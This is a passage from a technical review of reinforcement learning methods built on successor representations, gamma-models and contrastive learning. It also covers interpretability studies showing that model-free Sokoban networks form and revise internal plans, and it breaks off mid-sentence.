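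Zheng and colleagues also questioned whether training finds the right vectors. F determines the policy π_z, but π_z determines what F should predict, so the target moves with every update. The usual proof that TD learning converges therefore doesn't apply, though this doesn't prove that training fails. They tested training on a three-state problem whose right answer they could compute. After 100,000 updates, the predicted densities were still off by about 0.04, and the policies were close to optimal but not exactly so.

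They removed the circularity by predicting the future of one fixed policy, the one that collected the data. F no longer depends on z, and the agent takes the action with the highest F(s, a)·z. In the three-state problem, the errors fell below one in a million within 40,000 updates, although this version had an easier target.

This simplified version, *one-step forward-backward*, no longer solves the problem of policy dependence. The rat would choose as it did with an ordinary table M learned from whichever behaviour produced the data, its habit or random wandering.

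Even so, it had a higher average score than the full method on eight of ten groups of benchmark tasks. The score rose from 246 to 645 on four-legged locomotion and from 271 to 378 on a simulated cheetah running task. Most of the other gains were smaller than the variation between training runs. Stable learning seems to matter more on these benchmarks than correct predictions about later choices, which fits the earlier finding that the best action can often be identified from the values of random play. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fall short on tasks that need several rounds of policy improvement.

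### Goals that are not sums of rewards

Even a perfect forward-backward agent can handle only tasks scored by a discounted sum of rewards. This excludes goals such as having the rat visit all three boxes equally often. However much food each box holds, the rat would do at least as well by always going to the fullest one, and if all three hold the same amount, always going to A is just as good. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to such goals by adding a bonus for random choice during training. The agent then has policies with every degree of randomness and searches through values of z for the one that best meets the goal.

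In *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026), Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud likewise search z, but to find a large collection of different good behaviours. A robot with a damaged leg, for example, could switch to a gait that doesn't use that leg. Searching the 50 numbers in z worked better than searching the weights of a policy network, especially on tasks with rare rewards.

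### Which changes the agent can handle

A trained forward-backward agent passes reward revaluation and policy revaluation, and fails transition revaluation. The table applies to a rat that has learned exact vectors for the original maze and then encounters each change only where it happens:

| Change | z | Value of L | Value of R | Choice | Correct choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A falls to 1 pellet | (1, 0, 4) | 0.81 | 3.24 | R | R |
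| B rises to 12 pellets | (10, 12, 4) | 8.1 | 9.72 | R | R |
| B rises to 20 pellets | (10, 20, 4) | 8.1 | 16.2 | R | R |
| X leads to C, and Y's usual door to A | (10, 0, 4) | 8.1 | 3.24 | L | R |

A single visit to a changed box can be enough to update z. When A drops from 10 pellets to 1, the rat subtracts nine times the backward vector of A from z, which immediately gives every action in the maze its new value. Unlike the rat with a policy library, this rat can go for the pellets in B without ever having followed a policy of going there. Its training data only has to include the door from Y to B.

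When the doors swap, the rewards stay the same, so z does too. No other z would describe the new maze correctly, because F and B both assume the old doors. The agent could resume training on the new steps, but correcting the value of L would also require replaying the step from S to X, much as in SR-Dyna. Bobrin and colleagues (2025), cited by Hu and colleagues, extend the method to training on environments with different dynamics, which prepares an agent for changes in the links as well as the rewards.

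The forward-backward rat has the same pattern of successes and failures as Musial and colleagues' low-risk drinkers in the virtual apartment. The match is weak evidence that people learn this way, since the participants had a few dozen trials and the humanoid had 30 million steps. An experiment could distinguish this explanation from a random-policy table by using amounts for which the two predict different choices, like the 12 pellets in B.

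## Models that sample or score distant future states

The forward-backward method approximates the successor measure with two short vectors. Other methods also train a neural network on this quantity. A *gamma-model* samples states the agent may reach later. *Contrastive reinforcement learning* trains a classifier to score how likely the agent is to reach a given future state.

### A model that skips ahead

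*Generative Temporal Difference Learning for Infinite-Horizon Prediction* (Janner, Mordatch and Levine, 2020) introduced gamma-models, which treat the discount as a 1 − γ chance of stopping after each step. A gamma-model is a generative model, a network that turns random noise into samples, and each sample is a state where the agent might stop. The probability of each state is its entry in the successor representation, counted from the next state onwards and multiplied by 1 − γ so that the probabilities add up to 1.

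To apply this to the rat's maze, add a state called "outside", where the rat goes after a run and stays. With γ = 0.9, a rat that goes left stops in X with probability 0.1, in A with probability 0.09, and outside with probability 0.81. The value of an action is the average reward in the sampled states, divided by 1 − γ:

Q(s, a) = E[R(sₑ)] / (1 − γ)

where sₑ is a sampled stopping place. With 10 pellets in A, the average is 0.9 pellets and the value of L is 9, the same as in a table that leaves out the present state.

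The direct way to train such a model would be to follow each policy for many steps and record where it stops. Janner and colleagues avoided this with a target that uses the model's own predictions. After a step from s to s′, the model for s and a should match the mixture

(1 − γ) P(· | s, a) + γ μ(· | s′)

where P is the distribution of the next state and μ is the gamma-model's own distribution for an agent that starts in s′. In practice, the training example is s′ itself with probability 1 − γ, and otherwise a sample that the model generates from s′. When the rat steps from S to X, a tenth of the examples are X. The rest come from the model for X, which outputs A a tenth of the time and "outside" otherwise. This gives the right probability for A, 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

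*The successor representation, gamma-models, and infinite-horizon prediction* (Janner, 2021), an essay on the method, compares this target with the usual target for learning values, R + γV. The one-step distribution replaces the reward, and the model's own prediction replaces the next value. As with values, the agent can learn about one policy from steps it recorded under another.

### One long jump or many short steps

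If γ is 0, the second part of the target disappears and every training example is the next state, so the gamma-model is an ordinary one-step model. If γ is 0.99, on average 99 of every 100 training examples come from the model's own predictions, and the states it samples are on average 100 steps ahead. The model then learns long-range predictions during training, as a value function does, whereas with a one-step model the agent has to compute them when it chooses an action.

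Janner argues that this difference in timing matters more than whether an algorithm predicts states or rewards. The timing of errors also differs. A one-step model's errors build up when the agent chains its predictions together, while those of a model with a large γ build up during training, because the model learns from its own imperfect samples. Changing γ shifts when errors build up but can't prevent the buildup.

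An agent can also chain jumps of medium length. To look ahead with an overall discount of 0.99, it makes a jump, stops with probability 0.01/(1 − γ), and otherwise jumps again from where it landed. Janner and colleagues proved that the stopping places then have exactly the distribution that a single model with a discount of 0.99 would give. Instead of stopping at random, they weight each landing place by the probability of stopping there. The last column shows how many jumps cover 95% of that probability:

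| Model's γ | Average length of a jump | Chance of stopping after each jump | Jumps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 step | 0.01 | 299 |
| 0.8 | 5 steps | 0.05 | 59 |
| 0.95 | 20 steps | 0.2 | 14 |
| 0.98 | 50 steps | 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 1 | 1 |

For control, Janner and colleagues made one jump with γ = 0.8 and used a learned value function for everything after it. The value of a state is then 5 times the average reward where the jump lands, plus 0.95 times the average value there. On simulated control tasks, this agent learned about twice as fast as soft actor-critic, a standard model-free algorithm, and reached similar final performance. The tasks had few dimensions, and they expected images and more complex bodies to be harder.

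A sample from a gamma-model shows a state the agent may reach, but not when it would get there. The agent doesn't need the timing to estimate values, because the model already includes the discount, but it would need the timing for a task with a deadline.

### How the jump length affects revaluation

The swapped doors show what the choice of γ does to flexibility. Suppose again that X now leads to C and Y's usual door leads to A, and that the rat has corrected its gamma-model in those two rooms but not at S. It chains jumps to get an overall discount of 0.9. If its first jump from S goes all the way to a box, it uses the outdated prediction. If the jump lands in X or Y, the next one uses the corrected prediction. Working through the probabilities gives

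L = 3.6 + 6γ and R = 9 − 6γ

With γ = 0, L is worth 3.6 and R is worth 9, which are the correct values. With γ = 0.9, the values are reversed and the rat makes the same mistake as a rat with a stored table. With γ = 0.5, L is worth 6.6 and R is worth 6, so the rat still goes left. It goes right whenever γ is below 0.45. The model-free and model-based answers are therefore the two ends of a continuous range, at least for this test.

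Carvalho and colleagues distinguish a predictive model, which an agent can run forward, from a predictive representation, which stores answers to particular questions about the future. A gamma-model with γ between 0 and 1 is both, because it stores where a policy tends to lead and the agent can run it forward again from any state the model samples.

However, shorter jumps don't help the rat find the 20 pellets in B if every jump follows its old policy. To find them, the rat has to consider a different policy after its first jump.

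### Longer jumps from flow models

Early gamma-models became inaccurate beyond 20 to 50 steps. *Temporal Difference Flows* (Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025) extended this range more than fivefold with *flow matching*, in which a network learns a velocity for every point and generates samples by moving random noise along these velocities.

Training a flow model directly on Janner's target works badly, because the model has to aim at samples from its own earlier version, and these vary a lot. Farebrother and colleagues split the target in two. The network learns to move noise straight towards the next state, as usual. For the longer-range part, it copies the velocity that its earlier version predicts from the next state, at the same point on the path from noise to sample. They proved that this reduces the random variation in training and that the benefit grows as γ approaches 1. On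 a set of walking tasks with γ = 0.99, the average squared error in value was 28, compared with 225 for the direct version and over 2,400 for two older kinds of generative model.

The model then took a policy label from a trained forward-backward agent as an extra input. At each step, the agent considered 256 policies, sampled 128 future states for each, and followed the policy whose samples had the highest average reward. This raised returns by about 30% over the forward-backward agent's usual choice. When the agent instead compared the policies by its own forward-backward values, its performance fell on average, so it had better policies available than those values could identify.

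### Planning in jumps

Generalised policy improvement compares policies as if the agent will follow one of them forever. Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models*, let the agent change policies along the way. Their agent had policies for reaching different places, and a gamma-model that took both the policy and the discount as inputs. To evaluate a plan, it sampled a future state under the first policy, sampled another from there under the second, and continued through the remaining policies. It then added up the rewards with weights that extend Janner's.

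The agent generated 256 or 1,024 candidate plans, depending on the task, chose the best, began to carry it out, and planned again as needed. This method is ordinary planning with a one-step model if the agent switches policy after every step, and generalised policy improvement if it chooses one action freely and then follows a single policy. In the rat's maze, a plan could join "go to Y" to "take the door to B", even if the rat had never done the two in one run.

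Farebrother and colleagues tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot in mazes and on a robot arm that moves cubes. On the long tasks, it did 89% better than generalised policy improvement and 201% better than planning one action at a time, averaged over several kinds of starting policy. With the best starting policies, it succeeded on 67% of attempts with four cubes, compared with 9% for the better of two earlier methods that learn a hierarchy of goals in training. For policies that imitated recorded behaviour, adding planning raised the success rate on the three-cube tasks from 9% to 92%.

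Planning helped little when the policies were too weak. In the largest maze, three of the five kinds of policy never succeeded on their own, and planning raised their success rates to only 1% to 3%. The useful jumps were of moderate length, between 50 and 100 steps. An extra training term made predictions beyond 200 steps more accurate but hardly changed the success rate. This fits Stojanovic and Proutiere's suggestion that successor predictions may be most reliable over short distances.

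Other work uses sampled future states to train a new policy once the agent learns its reward, instead of searching at every choice. *Intention-Conditioned Flow Occupancy Models* (2025) describes a flow model trained on recordings without rewards, which also takes as input what the person or agent in each recording was trying to do. Compared with other pretraining methods, it improved median returns by a factor of 1.8 and success rates by 36%.

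Flow models need many passes through the network for each sample, both for the training targets and for estimating values. *Occupancy Modeling via Drifting* (Uhrich, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) replaces the flow with a network that produces a sample in one pass. During training, its samples move towards samples from the target and away from one another. Because differentiating through one pass takes little compute, the agent can adjust an action directly to raise the predicted reward, without first training a separate value network. On four groups of simulated control tasks, the one-pass model did about as well as a flow model, and this direct way of learning a policy did better than the usual one. The extra input for intentions helped but wasn't essential.

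### Telling real futures from random ones

An agent can choose an action without generating future states, by estimating how much more likely each action makes a particular future state. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) showed that a classifier can learn to make this estimate.

The classifier receives a state s, an action a and another state g. Half the time, g is a future state from the same run, reached after a random number of steps drawn with the same stopping rule as in a gamma-model. The other half, g comes from a random point in the data. Two networks turn (s, a) and g into vectors φ(s, a) and ψ(g), whose dot product is the score f(s, a, g). The classifier's probability that g is such a future state is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ).

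Let p(g | s, a) be the probability that a real example is g, and p(g) the probability that a random example is g. Among all the examples that pair (s, a) with g, the fraction that are real is

p(g | s, a) / [p(g | s, a) + p(g)]

The best possible classifier outputs exactly this fraction. Setting it equal to 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ) and rearranging gives

f(s, a, g) = log [p(g | s, a) / p(g)]

The numerator of this ratio, p(g | s, a), is a value, the expected discounted reward of an agent that receives 1 − γ whenever its next state is g. This holds because each entry of M is the value a state would have if the only reward were a 1 at a single state, and p(g | s, a) is the entry for g, counted from the next state and multiplied by 1 − γ. The score is the logarithm of this value minus log p(g). Since log p(g) is the same for every action, the action with the highest score also has the highest value.

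For example, suppose the rat goes left and right equally often in the data, and both the real and the random examples come from its choices at S. Box A is the real future state 9% of the time after L and never after R, so it makes up 4.5% of the random examples. The ratio for L is 9/4.5 = 2, and the classifier gives A a probability of two thirds. If the rat had gone right three times as often as left, A would be rarer among the random examples and the ratio would be 4, but L would still have the higher score.

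The forward-backward method's dot product is the same ratio without the logarithm, apart from a factor of 1 − γ. In principle, an agent could use the classifier's scores to value any reward, by averaging eᶠ times the reward over the data. Eysenbach and colleagues studied only goal-reaching and left other rewards as an open problem.

They also tested a model of the full distribution of future states, which did best when the goal was only a position in a maze but struggled when goals had many dimensions. On two tasks in which a robot arm had to move an object using camera images, the classifier succeeded in fewer than half of its attempts, but no other method made any progress. A model of the full distribution has to account for every pixel, while a classifier needs only enough detail to tell real futures from random ones.

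### What the classifier learns from old runs

The scores describe the behaviour in the data, which mixes runs towards many goals, rather than the value of a policy that always heads for g. The agent therefore trains a policy to choose high-scoring actions for each goal, collects new runs with it, retrains the classifier, and repeats. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that each round approximately improves the policy if the states and actions fit in a table, the classifier is perfect, and the agent discards runs that would have been much more or less likely had it been aiming for the place it reached. In practice, discarding runs could hurt performance, so they left this step out of their main experiments.

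The basic method learns from complete stretches of experience and never uses its own predictions as targets. This makes it simpler than TD learning, but it handles transition revaluation poorly. If the doors swap and the rat learns this in X and Y, its recorded runs from S still end in the old boxes. Replaying them would only reinforce the old scores, so the classifier would need a fresh run from S, whereas SR-Dyna can correct its table by replay. C-learning, an earlier method that Eysenbach and colleagues showed to be related to theirs, trains a similar classifier by TD learning.

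### Very deep networks

Networks for reinforcement learning usually have two to five layers, while large image and language models can have hundreds. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues used contrastive reinforcement learning to train much deeper reinforcement learning networks in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025). The classifier learned to pick out the real future state from a batch of states, scoring each one by the distance between φ(s, a) and ψ(g). They added shortcut connections, which carry information past several layers at a time, to keep training stable.

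The experiments compared networks of 4 to 64 layers on ten simulated tasks, counting how many of 1,000 steps the agent spent near its goal. The deeper networks scored 2 to 5 times as high as the 4-layer ones on robot-arm tasks, more than 20 times as high in long mazes with a four-legged robot, and more than 50 times as high on tasks with a humanoid. These ratios are large partly because the small networks scored poorly. The scaled-up method beat five other algorithms on eight of the ten tasks.

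Performance often jumped at a particular network depth, such as 8 layers in one maze and 64 in another. The humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the goal with 4 layers, but walked upright with 16. When a wall stood in the way, it still struggled on the ground with 64 layers, but with 256 it learned to vault over the wall, or to sit on it and wriggle across. Performance kept improving up to 1,024 layers, although training was unstable at that size and Wang and colleagues had to keep the network that chooses actions at 512.

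Wang and colleagues trained a deep and a shallow network on the same experience, which a third network collected. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the third network was deep, but both did poorly when it was shallow, because the data covered too little of the environment. Deep networks therefore collected better data and learned more from it.

In a maze where the robot first had to move away from its goal, a 4-layer network gave high scores to places close to the goal in a straight line, even behind a wall, while a 64-layer network gave high scores along the actual route. Dayan wanted the successor representation to have this same property in a grid with a barrier.

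In another test, Wang and colleagues trained the agent only on goals at most 3 units away, then tested it on goals up to 6 units away around a wall. The 4-layer network reached only the nearest of these goals, while the 64-layer network sometimes reached the furthest. The deeper network had to some extent joined short trips into a longer one, although the training rule does not do this explicitly.

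Three standard algorithms that learn values by TD learning did no better, or did worse, with more than 4 layers. Wang and colleagues suspect that classification is easier to scale than predicting values, as it has been for language models. They also found little evidence that more layers helped when the agent learned only from previously recorded data.

Later work suggests that small networks were less limited than these results imply. In *Three Steps at a Time* (2026), the classifier receives sequences of three actions instead of single ones. On a hard maze, a 2-layer network trained this way did about as well as a 16-layer network trained on single actions, and the change helped or made no difference at every depth tested. *ANCRe* (2026) compares networks at 16 and 64 layers and reports that standard shortcut connections make poor use of the extra layers, while a different pattern of connections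 does better. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses contrastive learning as its baseline because it was the main goal-reaching method known to improve consistently with depth.

### Finding a route without looking ahead

Contrastive learning is model-free in the same sense as TD learning of M, and the agent never generates a future state or compares possible paths. But its scores contain the same long-range predictions about states as the successor representation, so a robot that goes around or vaults over a wall to reach a goal it has just received may look as if it is planning when it is only following scores learned in training.

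Explicit planning can still improve such an agent a lot. The starting policies in the 2026 study by Farebrother and colleagues included some trained by contrastive learning. Without planning, these policies reached the goal in the largest maze 16% of the time and solved the three-cube tasks 1% of the time. Planning in jumps raised these rates to 29% and 73%. Farebrother and colleagues think the dot product of two lists captures the robot's position in a maze well but misses details about objects, so some of the gain on the cube tasks may come from making up for poor scores.

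## Planning found inside networks trained without a model

An agent that plans can use extra time before moving to work through more possibilities, while an agent that follows scores stored in training gains nothing by waiting, because the scores don't change. Researchers have used this difference to look for planning in neural networks trained without a model, mostly on the puzzle game Sokoban. One of these networks works out routes before it moves, and any account based on successor predictions would have to explain this.

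### A game with no way back

In Sokoban, the player moves around a grid with walls and has to push every box onto a target square. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one bad push can make a level impossible to finish.

Suppose a corridor has a target at its entrance, with a box right next to it, and another box and target at its far end. Pushing the first box onto the entrance target earns an immediate reward but blocks the corridor and loses the level. The player should instead push that box out of the way to reach the other box and target, which may be more than a dozen squares away.

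Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a deep repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) network on 900,000 Sokoban levels. Its memory has the same layout as the board, with a list of numbers for every square. Each layer updates a square's numbers using the board, the other layers and its own earlier numbers in the surrounding three-by-three patch. The main version, DRC(3,3), has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move, making nine layer updates. Each run-through is called a "tick". Another connection gives every square a summary of the whole board. The design has no built-in search or simulation of moves.

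The network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate, v, of the value of the current situation. The reward is 10 for finishing a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target and −1 for pushing one off, with a small penalty for each step. Training made a move more likely if the return that followed it, g, was higher than v, and less likely if g was lower. Training never required the network to predict the next board, so the method is model-free.

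After a billion steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of test levels. Three networks with planning built in solved between 56% and 84%, and a large standard network solved 96%. When Guez and colleagues trained DRC(3,3) on only 10,000 levels, it did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on its training levels, whereas a smaller version did 33.5 points worse.

In another test, trained networks had to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. They received no new information during these steps but kept computing. This improved their performance by about 5% on medium-difficulty levels, each of which a weaker network had failed ten times. An ordinary recurrent network, whose memory is not laid out like the board, did not improve.

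Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They looked for agents that cope with new situations, learn from little data and benefit from extra time, and the DRC did all three.

### Reading a plan from the network's memory

Learned rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside a DRC(3,3) network in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They defined planning as forming plans, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and acting on them, with or without an explicit model. Their agent had trained for 250 million steps and solved 97.3% of new levels.

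They guessed that the network would store its plan square by square, using two concepts:

- Agent approach direction: will the agent step onto this square again, and if so, from which direction?
- Box push direction: will the agent push a box off this square again, and if so, in which direction?

Each concept has five possible labels: up, down, left, right and never. The correct label depends on what the agent does later, so Bush and colleagues could assign it only after a run had ended.

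They then trained *linear probes* to predict the labels. A probe takes the 32 numbers that one layer of the network stores for a square, computes a weighted sum of them for each label, and picks the label with the highest sum. With only 160 weights, it can't work out a route itself, so it can succeed only if the network has already computed most of the answer. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw board.

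Most squares never have a box pushed off them, so a probe could usually be right by always answering "never". Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which is high only if a probe finds most of the true cases of a label and rarely gives that label wrongly. A perfect score is 1. These are the averages over the five labels for the network's middle layer:

| What the probe reads | Agent approach direction | Box push direction |
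|---|---|---|
| Network's memory, one square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Raw board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Network's memory, 3 × 3 squares | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Raw board, 3 × 3 squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |

Probes on the network's memory did hardly any better when they also read the neighbouring squares, so the network seems to store each part of the plan at the square it concerns. Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores a list of its next ten moves. Probes for this list read a layer's whole memory but did only a little better than probes on the raw board, so the plan is more like a set of directions attached to squares than a list of moves.

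### Searching from both ends

To see how the plan forms, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 levels and read its plan after each of the 15 ticks. The plan matched the agent's later behaviour better as the ticks went on.

In pictures of the arrows, some paths grew forward from boxes and others grew backward from targets until they met. Several could grow in the same tick. Bush and colleagues describe this as parallelised bidirectional search.

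*Bidirectional search* looks for a route from both ends at once. With four possible moves at each step, two five-step searches that meet in the middle check 2 × 4⁵ = 2,048 sequences, compared with about a million for one ten-step search. The network doesn't list sequences, but growing both halves of a route at once still saves it time. It updates every square in each tick, so it can extend the routes of several boxes in parallel, whereas a standard search algorithm extends one position at a time. Sokoban suits bidirectional search because the starting points, the boxes and the targets, are obvious.

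In some levels, the network first planned to send two boxes to the same target, then gave one a different target. In others, it dropped a short route that would have blocked the way to another box. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the arrows changed to a route around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the network sometimes kept its longer route. Bush and colleagues take the changes of plan as signs that the network evaluates its plans. The evidence is qualitative, since they chose the examples and designed the levels to make plans easy to see.

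Bush and colleagues built 80 blocked-corridor levels for each of four corridor lengths. With corridors of 2 squares, the agent solved at least half of the levels with no extra steps. With corridors of 6, 10 and 14 squares, it needed one, two and three extra steps to do so. This is what one would expect if the network has to extend a path back from the far end before it can detect the conflict at the entrance. A fixed rule for recognising blocked corridors would not obviously need more time for longer ones.

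### Changing the plan

A probe can find information that the network doesn't use, so Bush and colleagues changed the network's stored plan to see whether its behaviour would change to match. The probe's weights for a label, such as "right", are a list of 32 numbers. Adding these to the network's activations for a square pushes its plan for that square towards the label.

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short option. The researchers then added "never" to the squares on the short option and the appropriate direction to the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent solved the level using the long option.

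| Layer changed | Agent takes the long path | Same, random numbers | Box takes the long route | Same, random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random numbers varied widely between sets, but the probe's directions did better in every layer. After the change, the plan the probes read from the memory usually showed the long route too.

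In another set of 200 corridor levels, the agent solved none without extra time. Adding the right arrow at the corridor entrance, or to the box beside it, let the agent solve many of them. This change to the plan had the same effect as more time to compute, which is strong evidence that the network uses extra time to improve its plan.

### When the plans appear in training

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. For each copy, they trained new probes to read its plans and counted how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels it solved with five extra steps at the start. The probes' performance and the number of additional levels solved rose together. The network began to benefit reliably from extra time only once probes could read its plans well.

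Many things improve during training, so this correlation would be weak evidence by itself. In a second, more specific comparison, the copies whose plans became more accurate over the 15 extra ticks also solved more levels with the extra time.

### Walking in circles to gain time

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC(3,3) network. A probe for box directions predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. Six extra steps at the start raised the share of levels solved by 4.7%, but more than 16 led to a slight drop. In levels that the agent solved only with extra time, without it the agent pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

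The agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step cost it reward. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that it did this to gain time, and several results supported them:

- Most circles began in the first five steps of a level, when a mistake could be most costly.
- At the start of a circle, the plan's F1 score was 51%, compared with 68% at the same point in other runs. It then improved about 60% faster per step than it did outside circles.
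- Making the agent stand still for six steps first removed about 75% of the early circles.
- When the researchers replaced each circle with the same number of steps standing still, the agent then followed its original path for at least 30 moves in at least 60% of levels.

They also trained new agents with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving. These agents stood still more and walked in circles less, but spent about the same total time on the two. The agent had therefore learned from reward alone both to plan and to delay when its plan was poor.

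Changing the stored plan was harder on difficult standard levels than on Bush and colleagues' handmade ones. Changing a box's planned direction worked 49% of the time on average, or 82.5% if a change to any of the three other directions counted. It often failed when the new push would have trapped the box. Changing the agent's own planned direction worked only 7% and 21% of the time on the same two measures, so the agent's plan for the boxes seems to matter much more than its plan for its own movements.

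### How the weights build a plan

Probes show that a plan exists, but not which calculations produce it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced part of the process in the network's weights. The network has 96 channels, 32 in each layer, and each channel holds one number per square. The researchers found that 59 channels are "path channels", which store planned movements directly. For example, a high number in a box-right channel means a box on that square will go right.

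Erasing what the path channels carried over from the previous step lowered the rate of solved levels by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

In a simplified case, a box stands in column 3 and its target is in column 6 of the same row. The network first raises activity in the box-right channel at column 3, where the box is, and at column 5, from which a push to the right reaches the target. One set of weights then copies activity one square forward, from 3 to 4, and another copies it one square back, from 5 to 4. The network now has a plan to push the box right from columns 3, 4 and 5.

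Other weights let a path turn a corner by copying activity from, say, a box-right channel to a box-down channel. These are weaker than the weights for going straight, so a path turns mainly when it can't continue straight. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers that stop a path from growing. The same weights that extend a path can spread these negative numbers back along it, which erases a dead end so another route can form.

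When two routes take different directions at the same square, the channels for those directions suppress each other until only the stronger one stays active. Removing the connections between a box-down and a box-right channel left two equally good routes active. Long-term channels don't take part in this suppression, so the network can plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

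The weights for a rightward push encode the box's move one square to the right, and the negative values mark impossible moves. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore describe them as part of a transition model, although the training objective did not require one.

The findings held in four more networks trained from different random starting points. They also led to a repair of the network, which had trained only on boards of 10 by 10 squares. Making its path-extending weights 1.4 times as strong let it solve a 40 by 40 level.

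### Does it compare whole plans?

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues doubted that the network performed search in the strict sense, which they defined as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the best. They couldn't find a stored value for each plan, and the levels on which the network needed more extra time were not those in which a standard search algorithm had to examine more positions. They had low confidence in this conclusion.

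The 2025 findings partly reconcile this with Bush and colleagues' account. The network does keep competing routes and remove bad ones, but it seems to do so square by square instead of scoring each complete plan. It usually chooses the shorter route, yet activity in the path channels doesn't fall as a route gets longer. The shorter route usually wins because its two ends meet sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make the network choose the longer of two routes.

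They call the network a *mesa-optimiser*, a term from AI safety for a trained system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning. Its goal differs slightly from the one it was trained on, because the reward penalises every step but the plan has no explicit record of its own length. They consider the difference harmless here.

### Other networks and games

The DRC's design suits Sokoban well, since both use a grid and each move affects only nearby squares. Bush and colleagues therefore repeated their tests on other networks. Two other versions of the DRC, one with nine layers and one tick per move and the other with one layer and nine ticks, also stored plans that improved when the agent stood still. In a ResNet, a standard image network with no memory between moves, probes for box directions became more accurate up to about the tenth of 24 blocks of layers, and probes for the agent's directions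 up to about the sixteenth. This network seems to refine its plan from layer to layer, with the boxes' routes worked out before the agent's path to them.

A DRC trained on a small version of *Pac-Man* also showed preliminary signs of planning. Bush and colleagues leave open whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) turns their findings into a list of criteria for planning in such agents. The plans should, for example, cover several future steps, improve with each tick, change when a route fails, and grow from both boxes and targets. Some criteria apply only to networks like the DRC, such as the requirement that probes find the plan in the memory of the ConvLSTM layers.

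### A forager that tracks its position

The evidence is weaker in an environment more like an animal's. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) used PPO, a standard model-free algorithm, to train agents with a recurrent network in ForageWorld, a 96 by 96 square arena where the agents see only a 9 by 11 window. To survive, the agents must find food and water, sleep and avoid predators. Eating depletes the food in an area for a while, so the agents have to move on and come back later.

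The trained agents first explored in widening loops and then returned directly to places where they had found food. They preferred places they had visited recently and avoided those where they had met more predators. Networks without a recurrent memory did much worse.

The researchers then trained simple decoders to estimate the agent's past and future positions from its memory. The estimates were better than chance for up to 50 to 100 steps in either direction. The paper describes the agents' planning-like behaviour as arising "purely through emergent dynamics".

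However, this result depended on an extra training objective, which required the network to predict its current position relative to where it started. When the researchers removed this objective, the decoders did no better than chance. Simmons-Edler and colleagues conclude that learning from reward alone did not lead the network to store its position. By contrast, Bush and colleagues' Sokoban agent developed readable plans without any objective for predicting positions.

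Decoding an agent's future position is also weaker evidence of planning than the Sokoban results. The extra objective concerned only the present position, but if an agent knows where it is and has regular habits, its position some way ahead is often predictable even if it never compares routes. Simmons-Edler and colleagues used decoding and the removal of the extra objective to measure how far ahead the agents planned. Neither method changes a stored plan to see whether the agent's behaviour changes too.

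The extra objective did help the agents to survive, but only in large arenas. In small ones, they did as well without it.

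## Does the successor representation explain planning in such networks?

Model-free rules can train an agent that has a successor representation, and such an agent can look as if it plans. The Sokoban networks also learned by a model-free rule and appear to plan, so the plans inside them might be a successor representation under another name. That explanation rests on four premises:

1. Model-free rules can learn long-range predictions of states.
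2. Such predictions are enough for the behaviour that researchers call planning.
3. The networks behave like agents that rely on such predictions.
4. The networks contain such predictions.

### Learning about states from reward alone

Model-free rules can learn to predict states when states are part of the training target, as they are in the TD rule for M and in contrastive learning. The Sokoban networks learned only from rewards, so they had no such target.

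A value is only a total of expected future reward, so it doesn't specify which states lie ahead. A network may not learn this information by itself, since decoders could find the foraging agents' positions only when Simmons-Edler and colleagues added position prediction to the training.

Training a network on many goals may teach it the information in the successor matrix M, even though training on a single reward does not. Each entry of M is the value a state would have if the only reward were one unit in a particular state. The correct values of one policy under as many linearly independent reward functions as there are states therefore determine all of M. A network that receives the reward function as input and gets all these values right must hold the information in M, even if it was never trained to predict future states.

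Sokoban comes closer to this than foraging does, because each level has its targets in different places and the network can see them.

### What an agent that can reach many goals must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result that needs only the agent's choices, not its values. The agent receives a goal and then acts. A simple goal is to be in a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of simple goals, or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth, n, is the length of its longest sequence.

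The theorem has these conditions:

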